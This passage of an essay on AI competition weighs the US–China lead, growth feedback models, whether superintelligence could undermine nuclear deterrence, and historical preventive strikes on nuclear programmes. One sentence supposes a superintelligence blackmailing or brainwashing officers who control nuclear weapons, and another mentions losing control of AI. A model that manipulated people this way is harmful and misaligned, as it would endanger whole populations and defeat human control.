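Ding's history is good evidence against sudden economic dominance, at least while people have to redesign the factories, but it is weaker evidence about weapons because a government can build one weapon without first transforming its economy. The Manhattan Project, for example, produced an atomic bomb about a decade before nuclear power stations supplied electricity commercially.

### Can a rival copy the lead?

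Aschenbrenner thought the United States was likely to lose its lead through poor security. He wrote that Chinese spies could easily steal the key algorithms from American laboratories, or even a finished automated AI researcher, which China could use to start its own intelligence explosion. Such a theft could cut a two-year lead to weeks.

Rivals can also copy advances without stealing them. According to Forethought, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, one graph in the announcement made similar systems much easier to build. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months.

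A state that steals an AI model still needs chips to run it. If two states use the same model to do research, but one can run ten times as many copies, the other will probably make slower progress. It would not be ten times slower, because many of the extra copies would duplicate each other's work. Theft would therefore shrink a rival's lead but not necessarily eliminate it.

Copying is also the main obstacle to a slower kind of dominance, in which one state outgrows the rest of the world without attacking anyone. If AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can use its output to make more workers, and its growth rate rises as it gets bigger. In Forethought's simple model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ has after t years reached

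Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where k is the strength of this feedback. If k is 0.01, economies that start at 2 and 1 reach 4 and 1.3 after 25 years, and 20 and 1.8 after 45. The larger one starts with twice as much output as the smaller and ends up with eleven times as much.

The United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output, and the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Forethought thinks a lead in AI might raise the American share above half. Even then, the US government would have to work very hard to prevent copying, including by stopping American companies from selling their best technology abroad. Most economists doubt that AGI would speed up growth much.

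RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models when such a lead fades and when it compounds, tracking the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology, AI use and hardware. As a greatly simplified example, suppose feedback adds 30 per cent to a gap each year and copying removes 20 per cent. The gap then doubles in a little over seven years. If the two figures are swapped, it halves in under seven. Thousands of simulations with different assumptions produced both kinds of outcome, and some leads compounded without any intelligence explosion. Sytsma also found that a follower gains most by acting early, while the gap is small. That finding concerns economic policy, but a frightened government could apply the same logic to a military attack.

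### How far ahead is the United States?

The best American models are better than the best Chinese ones, but estimates of the gap differ. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index shows the gap holding steady. The UK's AI Security Institute sees it narrowing. Leading Chinese open-weight models were six to ten months behind for most of 2025 and later only four to seven, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag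 could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

The lead looks tiny on other measures. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. These figures can be consistent with a lag of several months. If the best scores on a test rise by 5 per cent a year, a 3 per cent gap takes about seven months to close.

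Comparisons of public models may also understate the American lead. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains that Chinese laboratories probably release a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months and very likely have much better models in-house. The gap may be wider in skills that matter for war. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American test of cyberattack ability in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

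China's computing capacity is limited more by chips than by buildings or electricity. It has data centres with a capacity of about 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States, and has announced or begun building another 50, according to figures in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), but it lacks enough advanced chips to fill them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 used as a standard unit, but gives this figure as reliable only to within a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no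 los chips*.

China's supply of chips will grow, but from a very low base. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to supply 73 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Meanwhile, Nvidia's computing power per unit of memory should rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying the two ratios for 2028 implies that Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei.

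If military progress ran at ten times its ordinary pace, the seven-month American lead would equal about six years of ordinary progress, far short of the Gulf War gap. The pace would have to be 43 times the ordinary one for the lead to equal 25 years. More chips could lengthen the lead during an intelligence explosion, and one successful theft could nearly erase it.

Nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be. None had a clear answer, and Qian infers from American policy that the answer is "the larger, the better". A government that thinks this way will never feel safe enough to slow down, and its rival will have more to fear with every month added to the lead.

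### How each state could gain or lose power

Reaching AGI first would not automatically make a state dominant, as Jacob Stokes argues in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The lead would have to produce real economic, political or military results. Stokes identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance, which Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) summarises:

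- faster growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over what people around the world read and believe
- new military capabilities
- the danger of losing control of the AI
- wider political consequences

These may not all favour the same country. The United States has better models and far more computing power, but China installs about 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, according to The Cipher Brief. If China obtained the design for an excellent drone developed by American AI, it might build more of them than the United States could. The last two items on the list could also weaken whichever country was ahead. A government that gave an unreliable AI control of its cyber forces might damage its own country, and one whose workers lost their jobs to AI might face unrest.

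Stokes also finds that China has not formally made AGI a national goal, although its latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths towards it. China invests heavily in AI for robots, which some researchers think could offer a different route to general intelligence. That makes it harder to judge which country is ahead, because a country behind in language models might be ahead on a route its rival has neglected.

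### Does an overwhelming advantage prevent war?

If one state is certain to win a war and both sides know it, they have no reason to fight, because the weaker one does better to accept whatever terms it can get. Aschenbrenner hopes for a peace of this kind. Once it is clear that the United States will win the race to superintelligence, he wants it to offer China a deal. The United States would share the technology's peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept limits on the technology.

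Powell's account of preventive war implies that the difficult period is the one just before that, while China could still act. Aschenbrenner recognises this. His proposed deal is partly meant to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western project, and he expects a strong temptation to disable an enemy's computing clusters before its lead becomes irreversible. The deal also faces the commitment problem, because it depends on a promise that nobody could enforce.

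A brief lead creates a temptation for the leader as well. In the earlier example, two states dispute 100 a year for ten years and war costs each side 50. Suppose a lead in AI gives one state a 90 per cent chance of winning this year, but its rival will catch up by next year and make the odds even. Fighting now is worth

0.9 × 1,000 − 50 = 850

to the leader. If it waits, it can expect at most the whole 100 this year and 0.5 × 900 − 50 = 400 from then on, or 500 in total. A state with a temporary lead is a declining state, even though it is ahead.

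Disagreement over the size of the lead is also dangerous. Like Japan before its 1904 war with Russia, the leader might be unable to prove its strength without losing it, since a cyber weapon often depends on a flaw that the rival would repair once it knew about it. Cyber weapons, which superintelligence could provide soonest, may therefore be useless as a visible warning.

Weisiger thinks the advantage of being first to AGI will be small, so wars over it are unlikely unless leaders believe the more dramatic claims. That is a large exception when the American president says "whoever wins AI, wins". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that some Americans want, and notes that people assert the case for seeking one more often than they demonstrate it.

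AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither the United States nor China is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony, since that would take a breakthrough the winner could keep to itself. That is reasonable on the evidence so far. A temporary advantage in cyber operations is much easier to imagine, because American models already have a large lead there and software takes little time to deploy. But the worked examples leave out nuclear weapons, and a 90 per cent chance of winning is far less tempting if the loser can still destroy the winner's cities.

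## Could superintelligence overcome nuclear deterrence?

80,000 Hours defines deterrence as persuading an enemy not to act by making the likely penalty outweigh any gain. Between nuclear powers, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States protect this ability by keeping weapons where an enemy cannot easily hit them all at once, such as in submarines, on mobile launchers and in hardened silos. If superintelligence enabled its owner to disarm a rival, the owner might gain a dominance that no lead in conventional weapons could provide.

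### The power to hurt

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished the power to hurt from the power to win battles. In most earlier wars, an army had to beat the enemy's forces before it could do much harm to the people behind them. A nuclear missile can destroy a city even if the army defending it is undefeated, so a state that is losing every battle can still threaten its enemy with ruin. Fearon builds on this idea in an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that neither AGI nor superintelligence is likely to reverse the change nuclear weapons made to war.

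Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of America's. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Today its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. Even with this superiority, the United States has not forced it to stop developing those weapons. Fearon reasons that if a huge economy and a far larger arsenal give the United States so little power over North Korea, the extra wealth and weapons from AI would not let one great power conquer another.

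North Korea is an imperfect example, because nobody invaded it between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006. It had China as an ally and could bombard Seoul with conventional weapons. Russia is a better example. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025, pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far superior. Yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war.

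Fearon argues that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence only if it gave its owner either the ability to destroy all of a rival's weapons in a first strike or a near-perfect defence against nuclear attack.

### Destroying every weapon at once

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI could create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide, and might locate every mobile launcher on land. It compares a state that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. Part of this is quite plausible. According to Winter-Levy, the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. AI could search all of them for traces of a launcher and greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bomb.

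To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to find every enemy nuclear weapon and destroy them all at almost the same moment. Submarines are the hardest to find, because the ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar, and engineers design the boats to be quieter than the sea. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could lose dozens of cities.

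Suppose a rival has 100 submarines and launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If those chances are independent, the attacker destroys all of them only 37 per cent of the time. Even at 99.9 per cent each, at least one survives about one time in ten. The chances would not really be independent, since a whole fleet might be exposed by one breakthrough or hidden by one deception.

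Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that more data and faster computers will not remove this problem. Lin (2025) explains Geist's reasoning in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book. Some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. To decide which data to ignore, an analyst needs a theory that cannot be derived from the data alone.

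The other reason is computational. Each suspicious signal might come from a real launcher or a decoy, and the software has to work out which combination best fits all the sensor data. Ten signals allow 1,024 combinations, and a hundred allow more than a million trillion trillion. Good software does not check them one by one, but for the hardest problems of this type, the work still grows too fast for any computer to keep up.

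Lin points out that this argument relies on mathematical results about the worst cases, and real battlefields may pose easier problems. An approximate answer may also take far less computing. That objection is fair when the aim is to win a tank battle, but an approximate answer is much less useful to an attacker who must find every submarine.

AI can also help the side that is hiding. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, describe "fog of war machines", automated systems that would plan decoys, fake radio traffic and false sensor readings. The hider knows where its own forces are and can test its deceptions on them, while the finder has to learn what a real launcher looks like from data the hider may have corrupted. Optimists have underestimated these difficulties before. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that it would become possible in the first quarter of the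 21st century to find and target anything moving on the surface of the earth, but that period has ended and mobile missiles can still hide.

Fearon adds that commanders can choose routes and hiding places at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. Good enough sensors might still see where the launchers went. His more serious objection is that nobody could test the attack. An air traffic system improves because it handles thousands of flights a day and engineers learn from its failures. A disarming strike would happen once, against an enemy trying to stop it, and thousands of steps would have to go right. A superintelligence could simulate the strike, but the simulation would rest on guesses about what the enemy was hiding.

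How sure would an attacker need to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula. Let V be the value of disarming the rival, D the damage from retaliation and π the chance that the strike succeeds. If the strike itself costs nothing, it is worth attempting only when

πV > (1 − π)D.

If losing its own cities would be 20 times as bad for an attacker as disarming its rival would be good, a first strike is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 95 per cent. If the loss would be 100 times as bad, the chance must be above about 99 per cent. The attacker would also have to trust its estimate of that chance. Nikita Lalwani, interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, asked whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

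A cyberattack might cut the links between leaders and their nuclear weapons, so the attacker would not have to find the weapons first. This may be the most plausible way to overcome deterrence, since even a bunker 700 metres underground needs a communications network. Fearon replies that states can disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and use codes printed on paper. The damage would probably also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links were restored.

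Fearon admits he has no answer if a superintelligence could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons. He thinks a debate cannot guide policy if it assumes AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, because there would then be no defence against any threat. But this argument is about how to make policy and does not show that such abilities are impossible.

### Stopping every missile

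The other way to escape retaliation would be to shoot down whatever the rival launched. President Ronald Reagan proposed a missile shield in 1983, and the United States is now pursuing another, called Golden Dome. A superintelligence might design better interceptors and coordinate thousands of them at once.

A defence has to be almost perfect to protect cities. If it stops 99 per cent of 500 warheads, five still get through. The attacker can add missiles, use cheap decoys or choose missiles that change course unpredictably. Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even harder than a disarming strike.

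Nuclear weapons also don't have to arrive by missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a state facing a near-perfect shield might try to smuggle weapons into its rival's territory. A superintelligence might detect the attempt, but its owner could never be sure it had found every weapon.

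Fearon considers the disarming strike and the missile shield separately, but an attacker could combine them. Suppose a rival has 600 warheads. A first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave 30, which no government would want to face. If a missile defence then stopped 95 per cent of those, only one or two would arrive. Neither system would have to be perfect. One or two warheads would still be a catastrophe for the attacker, but a government that thought its survival was at stake might accept it.

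### Would today's obstacles stop a superintelligence?

Pimpale (2026) replies to the sceptics in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the obstacles have mostly been cost, not physics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, building a missile shield would make sense. Surveillance satellites and underwater drones could become cheaper in the same way. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

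Pimpale's evidence supports less than a tenfold reduction in costs. At two American rocket companies, research and administration account for about 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require AI to remove most of the cost of materials, components and factory work. Pimpale expects components to get much cheaper too, because much of their price pays for design and testing, but this is a forecast.

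A state that is behind in AI would also have some cheap responses. It could cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers or make real ones drive faster. It would only have to keep its rival from being confident of success, which would not require matching the rival's spending.

For a country trying to replace vulnerable nuclear weapons, time may be a bigger problem than money. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. If AI compressed decades of research into a few years, an arsenal could become vulnerable long before its replacement was ready. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, concludes that nuclear weapons would only buy time for a country without comparable AI.

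But the leading state would need time too. To track submarines everywhere or build a missile shield, it would have to manufacture a vast amount of equipment and learn to use it. Rivals would see much of this and could respond. Winter-Levy considers software more worrying, because an AI that got much more out of existing satellite data would leave no visible sign. A rival might not know for months that its launchers were no longer hidden.

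Even then, the leading state might not attack. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. American leaders did not want another war and doubted the public would tolerate starting one. Fearon thinks a planned first strike would remain unlikely even if AI made it more likely to succeed, because few political aims would be worth the risk.

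Together, these arguments suggest that a reliable disarming strike is unlikely soon after a state builds superintelligence, especially against an arsenal as large as Russia's. They are much less convincing if the state keeps a large lead for ten years, because by then it could have built the satellites and interceptors, and nobody knows what else it might have invented.

### What a frightened state might do

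In the same volume as Fearon's essay, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage warn that a state might attack because it feared that its rival was close to being able to disarm it, even if the rival was not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly note in *Against racing to AGI* that the mere impression that a rival can find a state's nuclear weapons may undermine deterrence. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks the more likely danger is a crisis in which each government fears that the other will strike first.

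The deception that protects launchers could also make leaders more afraid of a disarming strike, even though it makes such a strike less likely to succeed. Geist and Blumenthal expect widespread deception to make the world more "jittery", because governments could no longer judge the balance of power and would suspect that any openness was faked.

States have ways to restore confidence in their nuclear deterrents, but several of them make war more likely. A government could adopt launch on warning, firing its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. This protects the missiles from a first strike, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war. A government could also load the targets in advance and disconnect the missiles from outside signals. This would prevent an enemy from taking control of them, but the government would also be unable to call them back.

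A government that feared losing its leaders or its communications might let a machine decide when to fire. The Soviet Union built the "dead hand", a system that could help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think such automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep a human in control of launch decisions but have not agreed on what that requires, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

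Some of these measures are much more dangerous than others. More submarines would make a state safer without making it quicker to fire, but they take a decade to build, while a government can switch to launch on warning almost immediately. A sudden breakthrough in AI would therefore push a frightened government towards the riskier measures.

### When war costs 600 instead of 50

In the earlier example, two states dispute 100 a year for ten years, and one of them expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 50 per cent to 10 per cent next year. With war costing each side 50, it attacks. If nuclear retaliation raises that cost to 600, fighting is worth

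0.5 × 1,000 − 600 = −100.

The declining state would now do better to give up everything in dispute and be left with 0 than to fight. A deliberate war is no longer worthwhile, although the shift in power is as large and sudden as before.

However, this assumes that the worst outcome of peace is losing the disputed revenue. A government that expected superintelligence to disarm it might also fear conquest or overthrow. Suppose it counts that as a loss of 1,000, and thinks it is certain if it waits but 50 per cent likely if it fights now. Waiting is then worth at most 100 − 1,000 = −900, while fighting is worth −100 − 500 = −600, so it attacks. It would still attack if it put the risk from waiting at anything above 70 per cent. But if it put the loss from nuclear war at 2,000, it would not attack even if it were certain that waiting would lead to its overthrow.

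Nuclear weapons can therefore prevent a war over a province or trade but fail to prevent one over the prospect of losing nuclear deterrence. Whether they fail depends on how bad the government thinks a nuclear war would be compared with living under its rival's power. No formula can settle that comparison, and leaders might disagree with their people about it.

Even when neither side would choose nuclear war, each can threaten to let a crisis escalate beyond either side's control. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which states bid by accepting more risk. The state willing to run the higher risk wins, and this may be the weaker state if it cares more about the outcome.

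Suppose two nuclear powers dispute an island. It is worth 100 to the stronger state and 300 to the weaker one, and a nuclear war would cost each of them 1,000. A state that values the island at V and would lose D in a war should accept a risk of war up to

V / (V + D).

The stronger state should back down once the risk passes 9 per cent, while the weaker one should hold out until 23 per cent. If AI improves the stronger state's missile defence and cuts its expected losses from 1,000 to 250, the stronger state should accept a risk of up to 29 per cent, so it can outlast its rival.

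So an AI system that fell far short of ending deterrence could still change which state gives way. That qualifies Fearon's conclusion that AI would give a state little power to coerce another nuclear state. The system could also make the crisis more dangerous. Before the change, the stronger state would have given way when the risk reached 9 per cent. Afterwards, if neither state is sure of the other's limit, the risk could climb to 23 per cent before one of them gives way.

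Limited attacks are possible too, because a threat to destroy a country's cities over a small attack is hard to believe when that country can destroy yours in return. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The next year, Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts on India's side of the line dividing Kashmir, and the two armies fought for more than two months. India's government kept its forces from crossing the line, and the war stayed limited. Fearon expects AI to be most useful in fights of this kind, over territory that neither side needs for its survival.

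A state could make the same calculation about sabotaging a rival's data centre. If it valued a successful attack at 100 and a nuclear war at −1,000, the attack would be worth making as long as the risk of nuclear war stayed below 9 per cent. The rival would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons in response to losing a data centre. It might destroy one of the attacker's data centres instead, and the attacker would then have to decide whether to stop.

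## What did states do when a rival was about to gain a powerful new weapon?

Since 1945 governments have often considered attacking a rival that was close to building nuclear weapons, but have rarely done it. These cases are the closest precedent for a race to superintelligence, and archives now show what leaders knew, what they feared and why most held back.

### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

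During the four years of the American nuclear monopoly, some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces the idea through military reports. General Orvil Anderson argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force meant to destroy America, so destroying that force first would be self-defence. In December 1947, a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini Island urged the government to change its definition of aggression to allow a first strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, bracketed those passages so that President Harry Truman would consider them carefully.

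Others wanted to give Moscow an ultimatum. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten war while it alone had the bomb. Scholars still disagree about whether he wanted war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that he meant the threat to prevent it.

Truman rejected preventive war, writing in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." The Air Force removed Anderson as head of its war college after he recommended preventive war in a 1950 interview. *Historical Trends on Preemption* gives Americans' moral aversion to starting wars as probably the most important reason for restraint. The diplomat George Kennan had also argued that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler.

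There were strong military reasons too. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In 1949 a study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the population behind its government. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's secret review of strategy from April 1950, similarly concluded that atomic bombing alone would probably not make Moscow surrender, and that the Soviet army could still occupy most of Europe and Asia. By then the Soviet Union had ended the American monopoly by testing a bomb in August 1949, when the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

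The atomic monopoly brought the United States less than its advocates had hoped. It did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Soviet blockade of Berlin that June. The National Security Council believed that American atomic superiority discouraged Soviet aggression. That may be true, but nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have attacked western Europe. The council also acknowledged that the United States was not prepared to threaten atomic attack to force the Soviet Union into agreements.

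### The Baruch Plan

The United States did try to negotiate. In June 1946 its representative at the United Nations, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. Under the plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

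The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead wanted states to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and work out the controls afterwards. Each side would have had to take the first risk under the other's plan. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories and stop its own research while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before it could check that nobody else was arming. At the end of 1946 a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

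Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) suggests that an earlier, more cooperative approach associated with Secretary of War Henry Stimson might have produced an agreement. That is hard to rule out, but in August 1945, before anyone had made him an offer, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. Inspection was another obstacle. The National Security Council later judged that effective control would require opening the Soviet Union so thoroughly that it would amount to changing the Soviet system.

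### China, 1963–1964

President John F. Kennedy came closer than Truman to attacking a rival's nuclear programme. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the episode from declassified documents. In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". That April the Joint Chiefs listed ways to pressure Beijing, including propaganda, sabotage, a naval blockade, bombing and a small nuclear strike. Their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, advised against using force openly without Soviet support, because China might retaliate and the war might spread.

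Kennedy therefore asked the Soviet Union for help. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because the countries without one were the most vocal. He was also in a bitter dispute with Beijing over who spoke for world communism, and could hardly help the United States against another communist state.

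In September the son of Taiwan's ruler proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men to the nuclear plant at Baotou without being shot down. He did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba two years earlier. Bundy later said that all this had been talk rather than serious planning. But a few weeks after Kennedy's assassination, the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a large conventional air attack.

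The planners also misunderstood their target. American analysts believed that a reactor at Baotou was making plutonium for China's first bomb. The bomb actually used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, so a successful raid on Baotou alone would have left the crucial plant standing. According to one State Department study, the Lanzhou plant might be impossible to complete, but it had been producing bomb-grade uranium since January 1964.

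Robert Johnson, who wrote that study, did more than anyone to weaken the case for an attack. He argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power, because the United States could devastate China and China could not yet reach the United States. He expected Chinese leaders to remain cautious. An attack would gain perhaps four or five years, and by then China would probably have rebuilt underground. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States much more than China. He also thought Johnson gave too little weight to how an attack would affect other countries that might want the bomb.

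On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to let China test its bomb unless a war broke out first. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador again and found that the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. On 15 October CIA scientists predicted a test within six to eight months, but China tested its bomb the next day.

Both sides of the argument were partly right. China did not use its bomb to conquer its neighbours, but India, which had worried about the Chinese bomb from the start, tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. The United States made clear it would not approve, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

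### Israel's attack on Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Iraq was already at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate. American officials later praised the raid for sparing them a nuclear-armed Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991.

Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid on the Osiraq reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb. Even a very advanced bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Iraqi scientists expected to make about 2 kilograms a year in the reactor, while the French estimated 4 and the Israelis 8. At those rates, Iraq would have needed between seven months and two and a half years to make enough for one bomb. At the CIA's estimate of 1 kilogram a year, it would have needed five years, and researchers working for the US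 Congress thought it would most likely take 10 to 30 years.

All these estimates assume that nobody would have noticed. To make enough plutonium, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times while French technicians worked there every day. If they had noticed, France could have stopped supplying fuel.

After Israel bombed Iraq's nuclear reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein released a leading nuclear physicist from prison and put him to work on a secret weapons programme. Its staff grew from 400 scientists to 7,000, and its budget from $400 million to $10 billion. By 1990 the programme's head expected to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb in 1993 or 1994. Within ten weeks of the raid, the US State Department's intelligence branch had warned that the attack might have made Iraq keener to acquire a bomb, according to The Independent's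 *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021).

Defenders of the raid reply that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved much harder, and that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, agrees that the new route was slower. But she concludes from Iraqi sources that Iraq had no secret weapons programme until the raid provoked one, and that a decade later it was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter thinks the weapons effort began before the raid, since Saddam reportedly ordered his scientists in 1979 to build a bomb. However, that report comes from Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom a former co-author accused of exaggerating his experiences in Iraq.

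Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor closed off one slow and closely watched route to a bomb and made Saddam more determined to find another. The Gulf War and the inspections afterwards stopped him, and Israel could not have counted on either when it attacked.

### The attacks on Iran, 2025 and 2026

A state's response to an attack on its nuclear programme may depend on how advanced the programme is. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state with little nuclear technology may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to finish. Syria, an example of the first kind, apparently never replaced the suspected reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Braut-Hegghammer gave Iran as an example of the second kind in 2011, because it could already make the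 material for a bomb but its leaders did not seem to have agreed to build one.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defences, commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could build a bomb within months. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. But American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the attack began. Israel also had an unusual opportunity, because in 2024 it had badly damaged Iran's air defences and Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain at Fordow.

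President Trump said that the bombing had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated that it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The attacks did great damage to the buildings but made the remaining danger harder to measure, because Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was.

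On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a wider war against Iran. Trump again said that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon, but he also promised to destroy its missiles and navy and urged Iranians to take over their government. Because the war had so many aims, it is weak evidence about what attacks on nuclear sites achieve by themselves. It does show that the two governments did not think the 2025 strikes had ended the danger.

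### When do states attack?

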